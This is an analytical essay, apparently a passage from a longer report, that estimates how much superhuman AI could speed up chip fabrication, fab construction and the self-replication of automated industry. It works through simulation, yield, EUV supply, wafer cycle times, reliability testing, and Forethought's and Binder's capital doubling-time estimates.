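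The Lam game shows how much money an accurate simulation could save. Each simulated etch took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, which would cost about 13 cents at an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, compared with $1,000 for a real recipe. A player with unrestricted access to the simulator could try 33,000 random recipes, enough to expect one success, for about $4,400, which is less than a twentieth of what the expert spent.

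But the recipe would only be as good as the simulator. Lam's researchers adjusted theirs until it matched the general behaviour of real recipes. The simulator divided the hole into a grid with 25-nanometre spacing, which is too coarse for the smallest parts of a modern transistor.

Neural networks can learn to imitate a process from data, which makes simulation even faster. *EPreNet* mentions one that predicts etching errors in two-dimensional patterns with an average relative error below 15%. Such a model can rule out bad recipes but cannot replace the final measurements.

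Data from real wafers are scarce. According to *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, chipmakers widely use empirical models of etching, which are fitted to experiments rather than derived from physics. These models are practical for familiar processes, but chipmakers have little data on new combinations of materials. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* warns that a model may then memorise the few known results without learning a general pattern.

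For materials, researchers can avoid part of this problem by training neural networks on quantum-mechanical calculations. The networks learn to predict the forces between atoms, so they can simulate new molecules far faster than the original calculations. A superhuman chemist could use them to screen millions of candidate resists before making any. Screening would reduce the number of failed materials, but it wouldn't reveal how a particular machine ages or what is leaking from its seals.

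In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses more generally what limits how much extra intelligence can help with a task. He lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

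Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, such as by inventing a new kind of experiment or building an instrument that collects the missing data. In a fab, a superhuman engineer might therefore need almost as many experiments as a human team at first, but far fewer once it had better instruments and models.

### Whether anyone could simulate yield

Yield is the hardest thing to predict because it depends on every step. Engineers who work on it have good reasons to doubt that even a very intelligent AI could replace production wafers with a simulation. Many interactions between steps are unknown, and a simulation can't include an effect that nobody has discovered. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Contamination, worn parts and small variations in materials can produce similar defects, and sometimes no sensor records the difference.

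Some defects appear only when a fab runs at full volume. Suppose a fault spoils one wafer in a thousand. A test lot of 25 wafers has only a 2.5% chance of containing a spoiled one, while a fab that processes 1,000 wafers a day will produce about one a day. Engineers need about 3,000 wafers to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Greater intelligence does not change these odds if the only evidence of the fault is a spoiled wafer.

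The obvious response is to collect more data from each wafer. *Artificial-Neural-Network-Driven Innovations in Time-Varying Process Diagnosis of Low-K Oxide Deposition* reports that measuring only a sample of wafers has become less reliable as processes have gained more steps, and argues for using sensor data collected while the machine runs. A builder that designed its own machines could put sensors where existing machines have none. It could also keep all the raw data, in case a signal that seems useless now explains a later defect.

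Better analysis could also find problems before they ruin anything. Suppose a hole fails if it is narrower than 18 nanometres, and the holes average 24 nanometres with a standard deviation of 1. If the widths follow a bell curve, about one hole in a billion fails. If the standard deviation rises to 1.2, failures become almost 300 times as common. Engineers who measured a few thousand holes could detect this change without seeing a failure. This method misses defects with a separate cause, such as a particle from a worn seal, because the widths of the other holes stay normal.

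The builder also wouldn't have to test every possible interaction. If only 20 of the 499,500 pairs of steps mattered, a perfect investigator could in principle identify them with about 320 yes-or-no answers. The true number would be much higher, because real data are noisy and some faults involve three or more steps. But a working fab produces many useful comparisons by accident, because its machines drift and its wafers differ. A superhuman engineer might learn a lot from old records that human teams have never fully analysed.

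The builder could also choose processes that are easy to predict, such as atomic layer deposition, in which the reactions stop by themselves. In the process with fast reactions, a dose of the first gas that is 10% too short makes the film 0.7% thinner if the intended dose is 0.87 seconds, but only 0.02% thinner if it is 1.8 seconds. The longer dose takes more machine time but makes errors matter less, so the builder would pay for more machines and run fewer experiments.

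Older process nodes offer a similar trade-off, because engineers already know how they behave. Older processors need more electricity and data centres, so older nodes are mainly useful for sensor and power-control chips.

The replies make it plausible that a superhuman engineer would need several times fewer production wafers to reach a good yield, but they don't show that it would need none. The AI systems discussed above tuned single steps or masks, and no published test covers the yield of a complete leading-edge process. For a new process, a builder should still expect to run wafers through the whole fab and find unpredicted faults.

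### Paying for the search

A builder also has to pay for the experiments before it can benefit from the cheaper method they reveal. If a new process needed 500 recipes at the Lam expert's cost of $105,000 each, they would cost $53 million, or only 0.3% of the cost of a $20 billion fab. Developing new machines costs more. ASML spent more than €6 billion on research for EUV lithography alone.

A tenfold cheaper fab would need cheaper versions of nearly every kind of machine. Suppose there are 20 kinds and each costs $2 billion to redesign, including prototypes and test wafers. The search then costs $40 billion, or as much as two present fabs. The builder has to pay present prices for most of this, because the cheaper machines don't exist yet. It recovers the money after building

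number of fabs = cost of the search ÷ (old cost of a fab − new cost of a fab)

If the cost of a fab falls from $20 billion to $2 billion, the builder recovers the cost of the search with the third fab. But if three complete attempts fail before a fourth succeeds, the search costs $160 billion, about as much as the world spends on fab equipment in a year, and the builder needs nine fabs to recover it. If the successful design only halves the cost of a fab, the builder needs four fabs to recover the cost of the cheaper search and 16 to recover the cost of the more expensive one.

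The search would therefore cost more than it saves for a builder that wants only one or two fabs. For a programme like Bernstein's, even the $160 billion search would add only about 3% to the estimated $5 trillion. Better predictions would be especially valuable for rejecting bad designs early, since avoiding each complete attempt saves $40 billion.

The builder can also reduce the cost by choosing a good order for its searches. If it first finds a way to make vacuum chambers and pumps at half the price, every later prototype that uses them will be cheaper. But the project will take longer, because the later searches have to wait for the earlier ones.

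## How long physical development takes

Developing a process one search at a time saves money but adds waiting, and a new fab already takes years. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. Ramping up output and yield to the planned level then takes another one to two years.

These years are made up of many waits that overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total time. The table's figures for concrete, EUV machines and yield come from an engineer who develops AI for one of Samsung's American fabs.

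| Wait | Usual length | What mainly fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching full strength | about a month | Physics (the chemistry of ordinary cement) |
| Start of construction to first production | 19 to 30 months | Habit and regulation, some physics |
| Ordering an EUV machine to receiving it | 12 to 18 months, longer in 2026 | Queues |
| Assembling an EUV machine | 4 to 5 months | Physics and queues for parts |
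| Setting it up in the fab | 3 to 4 months | Physics and habit |
| Qualifying a production line (proving that it works reliably) | up to a year, sometimes more | Wafer trials and habit |
| A wafer's passage through an advanced fab | about 90 days | Mostly queues |
| Raising the yield | 1 to 2 years | Successive wafer trials |
| Standard reliability test for a new chip | 6 weeks | Physics of ageing, industry standards |

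### Buildings and machines

Physics explains little of the time construction takes. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) compared 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Production began an average of 682 days after construction started, with averages of 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while in China it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Concrete hardens as fast in Arizona as in Japan, so hardening time does not explain the regional gap. The figures exclude time spent on permits before construction starts.

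Exyte's figures of 19 months for a fab in Taiwan and 38 in the United States may overstate the difference between the two countries. As TrendForce (2025) reports them, the American figure runs from permits and design to the start of production, while the Taiwanese one seems to cover only construction. VerWey uses the same start and end points for every country and finds that American fabs took 43% longer than Taiwanese ones in the 2010s.

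A fab's size seems to have little effect on how long it takes to build. Fabs that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month took about as long as ordinary fabs, with averages ranging from 655 days in China to 731 in Taiwan. Large projects can employ more crews at once, so building more capacity doesn't have to take much longer.

TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how much of a schedule can be a matter of choice. TSMC finished the building in 2025. Workers then have to fit out the interior and check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before the production machines go in, according to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. TSMC planned to start installing them between July and September 2026. Qualifying the lines can then take up to a year, or longer for advanced chips that take more than 1,000 steps to make, according to TrendForce's *TSMC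 Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025).

TSMC originally planned mass production for 2028 but moved it to the second half of 2027 after American customers asked for chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, 2026). For later construction in Arizona, the company reportedly wants to cut building time to two years (New Electronics, *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years*). That would be six months faster than the American average in the 2010s, but still slower than the Japanese average.

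For machines, the order backlog is now a bigger problem than assembly. Euronext's *ASML raises 2026 forecast* reports that by July 2026 customers had booked nearly all of ASML's EUV output through 2027. Jacobs's *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* points out that assembly can stall when a single part is missing. Customers also need time to prepare cleanrooms and power supplies.

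ASML has shown that part of the delay is habit. It normally tests a machine in its own factory, takes it apart, ships it and tests it again at the customer's fab. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, it skipped some factory tests so customers could start sooner. This made it more likely that faults would first be found in the customer's cleanroom, where repairs take up space and time that the fab could use for production.

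A chipmaker can also avoid the queue by getting more from machines it already has. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that TSMC is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, which reduces its 5 nm output. In an interview published by ASML (2026), the company's finance chief says many of its upgrades are now mainly software and take little machine time to install.

New kinds of machines take longer to reach production. Intel finished installing the first commercial High NA machine at its research site in Oregon in 2024. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using the technology to make a product in high volume. The minimum may be shorter than those two years, because Intel had little reason to hurry. It uses High NA for only some layers of some of the processors, and its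 older EUV machines can print the same layers.

### Why a wafer takes 90 days

If a chip has 80 patterned layers, 90 days works out at about 1.1 days per layer. The wafer spends most of that time waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random and processing times vary randomly, the average time at a machine is

time at the machine = s ÷ (1 − u)

Here s is the processing time and u is the share of time the machine is busy. Waiting and processing together take four times the processing time when the machine is busy 75% of the time, and ten times when it is busy 90% of the time. Real fabs control the flow of wafers better than the formula assumes, but they face the same trade-off. Reducing u from 90% to 75% requires 20% more machines for the same output, which adds $3 billion for a fab with $15 billion of machines.

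Better scheduling is a cheaper way to speed up a fab. Between 1996 and 1999, Samsung worked with the Berkeley engineer Robert Leachman to improve how its memory fabs released and scheduled wafers, and cut their cycle time from more than 80 days to less than 30. Those chips had perhaps 25 layers, so the improved pace was about 1.2 days per layer. Today's fabs already run at about that pace, so an AI probably couldn't repeat the full reduction.

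Engineers can speed up an experiment much more than normal production by giving its wafers priority. In the queue model, wafers at a machine that is busy 90% of the time spend 10 times the processing time there. If wafers that use 5% of the machine's capacity go first, their time falls to about 2 times the processing time, while the other wafers' time rises by only 5%. If half of all wafers had priority, the other half would take 74% longer than with no priority, so this works only for a small share of the fab's output.

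Sending one wafer instead of a full lot helps too. Fabs usually move wafers in lots of 25. At a machine that processes one wafer every three minutes, each wafer spends 72 of the lot's 75 minutes waiting for the others. Over 1,000 such steps, the lot spends 52 days in machines, while a single wafer would spend two. Allowing 15 minutes per step to move and load the single wafer brings its total to 12.5 days. If another 50 steps are furnace treatments of five hours each, it needs about 23 days. (The step times are invented, but a cycle of about a month seems achievable.)

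To keep that wafer moving, the fab may have to leave machines idle until it arrives. Ten idle minutes at each of 1,000 steps add up to 167 machine-hours. A $6 million machine that lasts five years costs about $137 an hour, so the idle time costs about $23,000, a small price for getting a result two months sooner.

Engineers can also run a short loop, which sends test wafers through only the steps in question. A loop through five of the 80 layers takes less than six days at the normal pace and uses about a sixteenth of the machine time of a full run. The loop can start with half-finished wafers from storage instead of bare silicon. A short loop misses faults that appear only after later steps, so some wafers still have to go through the whole process.

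Running trials in parallel saves time but uses more wafers. Suppose an engineer wants to find where a process starts to fail among 64 possible values of one setting. Testing the middle value each time and discarding half of the range takes six rounds and six wafers. Testing seven values at once takes two rounds and 14 wafers, and testing every boundary between values takes one round and 63 wafers. With 90-day cycles, these plans take 18, six and three months. The fastest plan uses 57 more wafers than the slowest, which adds about $700,000 at $12,400 per wafer. But if two settings affect each other, testing every combination in one round would take nearly 4,000 wafers.

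Removing steps shortens every cycle, including those in normal production. A 7 nm process needs up to 34 patterning steps without EUV machines but nine with them, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. At 1.1 days each, the extra 25 steps add about four weeks to each cycle, so a builder that chose 7 nm without EUV to avoid ASML's queue would learn more slowly from full-process trials.

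### Accelerated ageing

A chip that works today may fail in five years as its insulating layers wear out and electric current shifts atoms in its wiring. Nobody waits five years to find out. Engineers heat the chips while they run, because many kinds of wear speed up with temperature. The acceleration factor is

AF = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins. E is the energy that a particular kind of wear needs to get started, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. For a chip that normally runs at 55°C, wear with an E of 0.7 electronvolts happens about 78 times faster in a test at 125°C. A standard 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks, then represents nearly nine years of use.

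At 150°C, the same ageing would take 12 or 13 days. But heat doesn't speed up all wear equally. If E is 0.3 electronvolts, the six-week test at 125°C represents about nine months of use. Too much heat can also melt or crack something that would never fail at 55°C. A hotter test therefore saves time only if the engineer knows which kinds of wear matter.

The usual test takes 77 chips from each of three production lots. Even if all 231 survive, engineers can be only 90% confident that fewer than 1% of chips would fail over the period the test covers. The test uses ovens and electrical testers but only a few wafers, so buying more machines for the fab wouldn't speed it up.

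Precise measurements might shorten transistor wear tests, because engineers can track how a transistor slows down instead of waiting for it to fail. For wear that grows with the fifth root of time, the change after 100 hours is already 63% of the change after 1,000 hours, and a good model could predict the rest. However, a prediction made at 100 hours would miss a kind of wear that starts suddenly at 500 hours.

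A builder that used its own chips could also install them before the test ended and replace the ones that failed. A data centre can tolerate some dead processors much more easily than a car can tolerate a dead brake controller. The danger is a fault that all the chips share. If they all wore out after two years, the builder would have to replace two years of production at once.

### Eight rounds or four

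If human engineers need eight successive 90-day cycles to develop a process, development takes 720 days, or about two years. A builder that needs half as many cycles, each a third as long, finishes in 120 days. The two reductions multiply, so development is six times as fast even though neither reduction is greater than a factor of three.

The result changes if the finished process also has to pass a six-month reliability test that nobody can shorten:

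| | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 24 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Half as many cycles, each a third as long | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Development in no time at all | 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Suppose a human team takes 24 months to develop a process, an AI takes four, and both then need a six-month test. The test reduces the AI's advantage from sixfold to threefold, because the totals are 30 months and ten. Even an AI that developed the process instantly would be only five times as fast as the human team. Since the test takes longer than the AI's development work, shortening it could save more time than better engineering. If hotter ovens cut the test to two months, the AI's total would fall from ten months to six.

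The builder could also start the test before development ends. If the first chips go into the ovens after two of the four cycles, the project takes eight months. But if the last two cycles change anything that affects ageing, part of the test has to start again.

### A forecast from inside a fab

The Samsung engineer forecast from experience how much AI would speed up chip-making if it did all digital office work at ten times human speed. His baseline is SEMI's projection that capacity for advanced chips, at 7 nm or below, will grow by 14% a year. With the AI, he expects that capacity to grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived immediately. For all chips, he expects growth to rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

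In both cases, growth becomes 20% to 30% faster. After three years, the world would have 8% to 11% more advanced capacity than without the AI.

He expects AI to help most with finding the causes of defects, planning factories and training technicians. He also expects it to save three to six months of construction time. But wafers would still have to pass through the fab, and ASML's suppliers would still have to make the parts for its machines. He thinks humanoid robots would add little because fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test it for months before trusting it. Human technicians can learn entry-level work in eight to ten weeks.

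The engineer calls his forecast of 20% to 30% a guess based on experience and reading. He describes the bottlenecks in detail but doesn't calculate the figure from them. He is 70% to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks and much less sure about what such AI could do. The AI he describes is also well short of superintelligence. It does existing office jobs faster, but he doesn't consider what would happen if it designed a lithography machine with a tenth of the parts.

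The short horizon also limits the forecast. By Wei's figures, a fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up, so most of the capacity that will open within three years is already under construction. Even a very capable AI would have little time to change that, though it might have a large effect over the following decade. The argument about robots mostly concerns technicians in finished fabs, but robots could matter more at construction sites and in the workshops that supply the toolmakers, where more of the labour is.

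He also gives one of his key numbers, ASML's EUV output, as about 65 machines a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is correct, but only for 2026. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, including a few High NA models. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026. It sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), which fits a yearly total in the sixties.

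### What would change his mind

The engineer lists five developments that would make him expect much faster growth. As of late 2026, none has fully happened, but some are better tests than others.

He would first want to see AI predict yield accurately without physical wafers. No published result comes close for a complete advanced process.

His second condition is that AI helps ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to add 30% to its capacity for 2027 and is studying another 30% or more for 2028, which would bring it to about 85 and then 110 machines a year. AI already helps the company plan the order of its production steps, according to ASML's *Financial performance*, but strong demand is the obvious reason for the expansion.

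EUV capacity is growing faster than the number of machines because newer models are faster. In 2025, ASML expected customers to add about 30% more capacity than the year before with about the same number of machines (ASML 2025, second-quarter investor call). Its next model, due in 2027 or 2028, should process 260 wafers an hour instead of 220. If ASML ships 110 machines in 2028 and all are the faster model, they will have twice the hourly capacity of the 65 in 2026. That is a large increase in two years, but 200 machines of the current model would have about three times the 2026 capacity.

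These plans also suggest that the engineer's baseline may be too low, because high demand alone may speed up growth about as much as he expects AI to. If roughly 300 EUV machines existed at the start of 2026, shipments of 65, 85 and 110 would increase the total by 22% to 24% a year. He expects advanced capacity to grow 17% or 18% a year with AI. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because newer chips use EUV for more layers, so each machine supports fewer finished wafers.

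The third condition is concrete that reaches full strength in hours instead of weeks. Special cements already come close. Road and airport crews use them to repair a surface overnight and reopen it in the morning. These cements cost more than ordinary ones, and nobody has built a fab much faster with them, because the month of hardening overlaps with other work. So this condition is a weak indicator of how fast AI could expand chip-making.

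His fourth condition is a new way of printing chips that avoids EUV and that manufacturers can scale up quickly. Substrate's X-ray machine and electron-beam machines are attempts at this, but none yet makes advanced chips in volume.

Finally, he asks for historical cases in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials. Aircraft design is a partial example, because simulation reduced the number of trials but didn't eliminate them. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 some 25 years later, because computers had become much better at calculating airflow. The 787 still reached its first customer more than three years late, largely because of problems with suppliers and assembly. An AI that only replaced experiments could face similar delays.

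### What delay costs

Delay costs money because capital in an unfinished plant earns nothing. For example, the owner of a $20 billion fab might spend $5 billion evenly over two years of construction, then buy $15 billion of machines and spend a year qualifying them. The construction money is tied up for two years on average, and the machine money for one. At a required return of 10% a year without compounding, that costs $1 billion for the construction and $1.5 billion for the machines. The delay therefore adds $2.5 billion, or 12.5%, to the cost of the fab.

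It matters a great deal which wait the builder shortens:

| Change | Cost of waiting | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion | |
| Construction takes one year instead of two | $2.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Qualification takes four months instead of a year | $1.17 billion | $1.33 billion |

Saving eight months on qualification is worth five times as much as saving a year on construction, because the machines account for most of the expense and have already arrived by the time qualification begins. This helps explain why TSMC could afford to leave its second Arizona building without machines for months. If that building cost $5 billion, an 18-month wait would cost $750 million. The same wait with all the machines inside would cost $3 billion.

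Machines also become outdated while they sit idle. If a slow start uses up one of the $20 billion fab's five useful years, the capital cost per wafer rises from about $6,700 to $8,300.

Slower construction also delays sales. VerWey estimates that leading chipmakers could produce roughly 500,000 wafers in five months, the difference between average fab construction times in Japan and the Americas. For a fab with half that output, a five-month delay would postpone $7.5 billion of sales at $30,000 per wafer.

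A builder that could double its industry in a year would require a 100% return instead of 10%, so waiting for the $20 billion fab would cost it $25 billion.

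## How fast automated industry could reproduce its own capital

When a builder makes everything itself, building a fab means giving up whatever else its factories could have made in that time. Doubling time, which is how long the factories take to produce another capital stock of the same size, is therefore a better measure of capital cost than dollars.

Suppose a builder owns factories worth $1 trillion at present prices, and they can produce $700 billion of new plant a year. If it uses all that output to add more factories, its industry doubles about once a year. At its initial output, the builder could produce a $20 billion fab in ten days and Bernstein's $5 trillion of fabs in seven years. It can finish those fabs sooner by making only general-purpose factories for the first two years. It then owns $4 trillion of them, which can produce the fabs in another 1.8 years, for a total of 3.8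 years. If the fabs cost ten times as much, the builder could first let its industry grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 years, and then follow the same 3.8-year plan.

The example ignores construction time and assumes that the factories can switch between products. A tenfold difference in price is a little over three doublings, so a lot depends on how long a doubling takes.

### Forethought's estimate

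Davidson and Hadshar made a rough estimate for Forethought in May 2025. They compared the physical capital of American manufacturers in 2022 with the value those manufacturers added in a year:

doubling time = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2 years

The published note gives both figures in billions, but they must be in trillions, since manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of the American economy, which produced about $26 trillion in 2022. The note also inverts the formula, dividing output by capital, though its worked example is correct. Neither error changes the result.

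The existing plants would take two years to double the stock of capital if the new ones stood idle. If every new plant went to work as soon as it was built, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 0.48 a year and double in 1.4 years. Assuming 8% of capital also wore out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust their two-year estimate mostly by judgment. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they consider this a small problem because companies in a hurry have built very ambitious ones faster. The calculation also leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to cost less than people and think running factories day and night would more than make up for the remaining expense. They also guess that superhuman management could raise productivity two- to fourfold. They conclude that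 doubling would take about a year or less.

They also used a second method, estimating how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so it would pay back a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price is based on spreading the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the makers have to keep building new factories, and the factory cost per robot rises about tenfold. This and the expense of building quickly raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI office work lowers it to about one year.

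The paper treats the second method as less reliable than the first. Even so, it concludes that early doublings would probably take "a few years", which is longer than either method suggests.

The first method is simple enough to check, but it counts goods such as breakfast cereal and medicines as if they could serve as machinery. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and construction firms that manufacturers depend on.

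### Binder's calculation

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes all of these in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts from Leontief's table A, which records what each industry uses up to make a dollar of output. He adds a table B for the buildings and machines each industry must hold per dollar of yearly output, and a table D for how much of that capital wears out in a year. If x lists the outputs of all industries and each grows at the same rate g, then

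x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Everything the economy makes goes into current production, replacing worn-out capital, or adding new capital. Nobody consumes anything.

With only one industry, the letters stand for ordinary numbers. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of parts and wears out 10 cents of machinery, and the industry needs $1 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. That leaves 50 cents for new capital, so g is 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g, or 1.4 years.

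Binder uses tables covering 398 American industries in 2017 to find the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate g. Economists call this maximum the Von Neumann growth rate. Compared with today's economy, the fastest-growing mix raises construction from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

The price of any one product does not affect g. If chips cost twice as much, a dollar buys half as many, but this applies equally to the chips that chipmakers sell and the chips that everyone else buys, so the effect cancels out. The method therefore suits a builder that never pays for anything.

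Assuming free labour and present working hours, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. He expects automated plants to run much longer hours. The table shows how his estimates change as he adds costs, first for plants that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, then for plants that never stop.

| Costs included | Growth per year, normal stops | Doubling time | Growth per year, no stops | Doubling time |
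|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Time to build and install | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two cases, so he estimates that it could reproduce its own capital in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

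### What the machines that replace workers would cost

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year. The robot body therefore costs 11 cents for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces. The AI that controls the robot runs in a data centre. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. If so, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, can replace about 130 workers. This adds another 5 cents of capital per dollar of yearly wages.

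If this capital had to earn back its full price every year, the machines would cost about 15% of a manual worker's wage and 5% of an office worker's. Binder's figure for the whole economy is roughly 8%, the figure used for AI labour in the invented supply chain.

The 8% is much less certain than the rest of the calculation. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, and at the top of it the data centre capital for each worker would cost nearly five times the yearly wage. Binder tests only a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing, which cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to 18 months. In a comment under the user name djbinder, he accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth severely, but he doesn't expect it to last because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

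### Ore, oil and construction time

A growing industry has to use poorer ores. If the ore's metal content halves, a mine must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs roughly twice the capital. In 1900, miners dug copper ore that was about 2% metal, and today's average is about 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would have to mine ore with 0.15% copper, which takes 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of metal as today. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them may rise 100-fold or more.

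This would hardly slow growth, because mining such metals uses very little of the economy's capital. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Builders could also use aluminium instead of copper in most wiring.

Oil is a bigger problem. A tenfold increase in the capital that oil and gas production requires would cut growth to 0.41 a year. Binder estimates that 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain, while expanding the economy fivefold with present methods would use 2,500 billion or more. At projected 2030 costs, an economy that ran entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, before allowing for construction time, and the rate with nuclear power would be 0.50.

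The 9-to-14-month range therefore seems too optimistic for a builder that gives up fossil fuels. Binder accounts for both poorer ores and new energy sources by doubling the capital of the mining industries, which only reduces growth to 0.70. If we start from 0.45 instead and apply similar delays, the doubling time is about 21 months. Four hours of battery storage won't last through the night, as Binder has acknowledged, and more storage would slow growth further. Binder says in his August article that doubling times for an electrified economy would be closer to two years than one.

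Binder assumes that money spent on construction is tied up for an average of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A project uses its materials gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a year of building. If the averages were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. The economy would then double every 18 months, even though every building would take four years to build, as long as a slow fab.

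### Methods for a world of cheap labour

The calculation so far assumes that robots do the same jobs as people do now, with the same tools and offices. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow with production methods suited to a world where labour is cheap and saving time is valuable. He uses only methods that exist or once existed, and considers four changes.

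Automated firms could do without anything they provide only for their workers, such as office buildings, staff lunches, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Binder trusts this saving more than the others, and it raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

AI systems could also run every plant as well as the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Bloom and colleagues found in 2019 that management, research, computers and workers' education explain about a third of such differences. Binder assumes that AI could eliminate that third of the gap, which would raise manufacturing productivity by about 12%.

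The builder could make its equipment lighter and replace it more often. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 20 years, while another does the same job but costs $60 and lasts five years. If wear is even over a machine's life, its yearly cost is

yearly cost = price × (required return + 1 ÷ lifetime)

| Required return | $100 machine, 20 years | $60 machine, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $10 | $15 |
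| 100% a year | $105 | $72 |

The durable machine is cheaper at a 5% return, but at 100% the short-lived one costs nearly a third less, because the builder gives up much less growth to make it. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so most of a 30-year machine's useful life adds almost nothing to its value when it is built.

The last change is to use more labour and less machinery. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which made sense as wages rose. If robot labour costs 8% of a human wage, the builder may prefer an older plant design that needs ten times as many workers but less capital. Binder models this with standard estimates of how firms respond to wages, but those estimates come from small wage changes, and he warns against taking the results too seriously.

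Binder therefore also looks at methods that industry has actually used. Government tables for 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987 show what each industry bought and held in those years. The growth rate that American production methods would allow with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Binder imagines each year's economy as an island that can trade comparable goods, such as electricity and aluminium, with the others. A computer chooses the best source for each good. Heavy materials come mostly from the oldest islands, and many kinds of machinery come from the 1987 island. Only the 2017 island can supply robots and computers.

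| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with delays | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without provision for workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 7 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, no provision for workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all comparable goods, better management, lighter equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 months |

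Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He did not repeat his calculation of ore and oil depletion for the older methods. These methods also would not directly help build a leading-edge fab, because nobody made today's leading-edge chips in 1987, but they might provide cheaper steel and electricity for it.

The inputs to these estimates vary a great deal in quality:

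| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What each industry buys | US government data for 398 industries |
| Capital each industry holds | Government data for about 70 broader industries, applied to the 398 |
| Hours that factories run | Government survey |
| How fast capital wears out | Estimates from the age at which firms retire it |
| Robot price of $30,000 | Assumption based on car production and robot makers' targets |
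| Computing needed to replace a worker | Carlsmith's estimate, uncertain by a factor of 10,000 |
| Construction times with AI | The fastest present examples, extended to whole industries |
| Share of the productivity gap that AI closes | One third from a statistical study, but a guess that AI can close all of it |
| Capital saved by omitting cabs, washrooms and car parks | A guess of 10% |
| How far equipment can become lighter | Estimates by Anthropic's Claude, without measurements |

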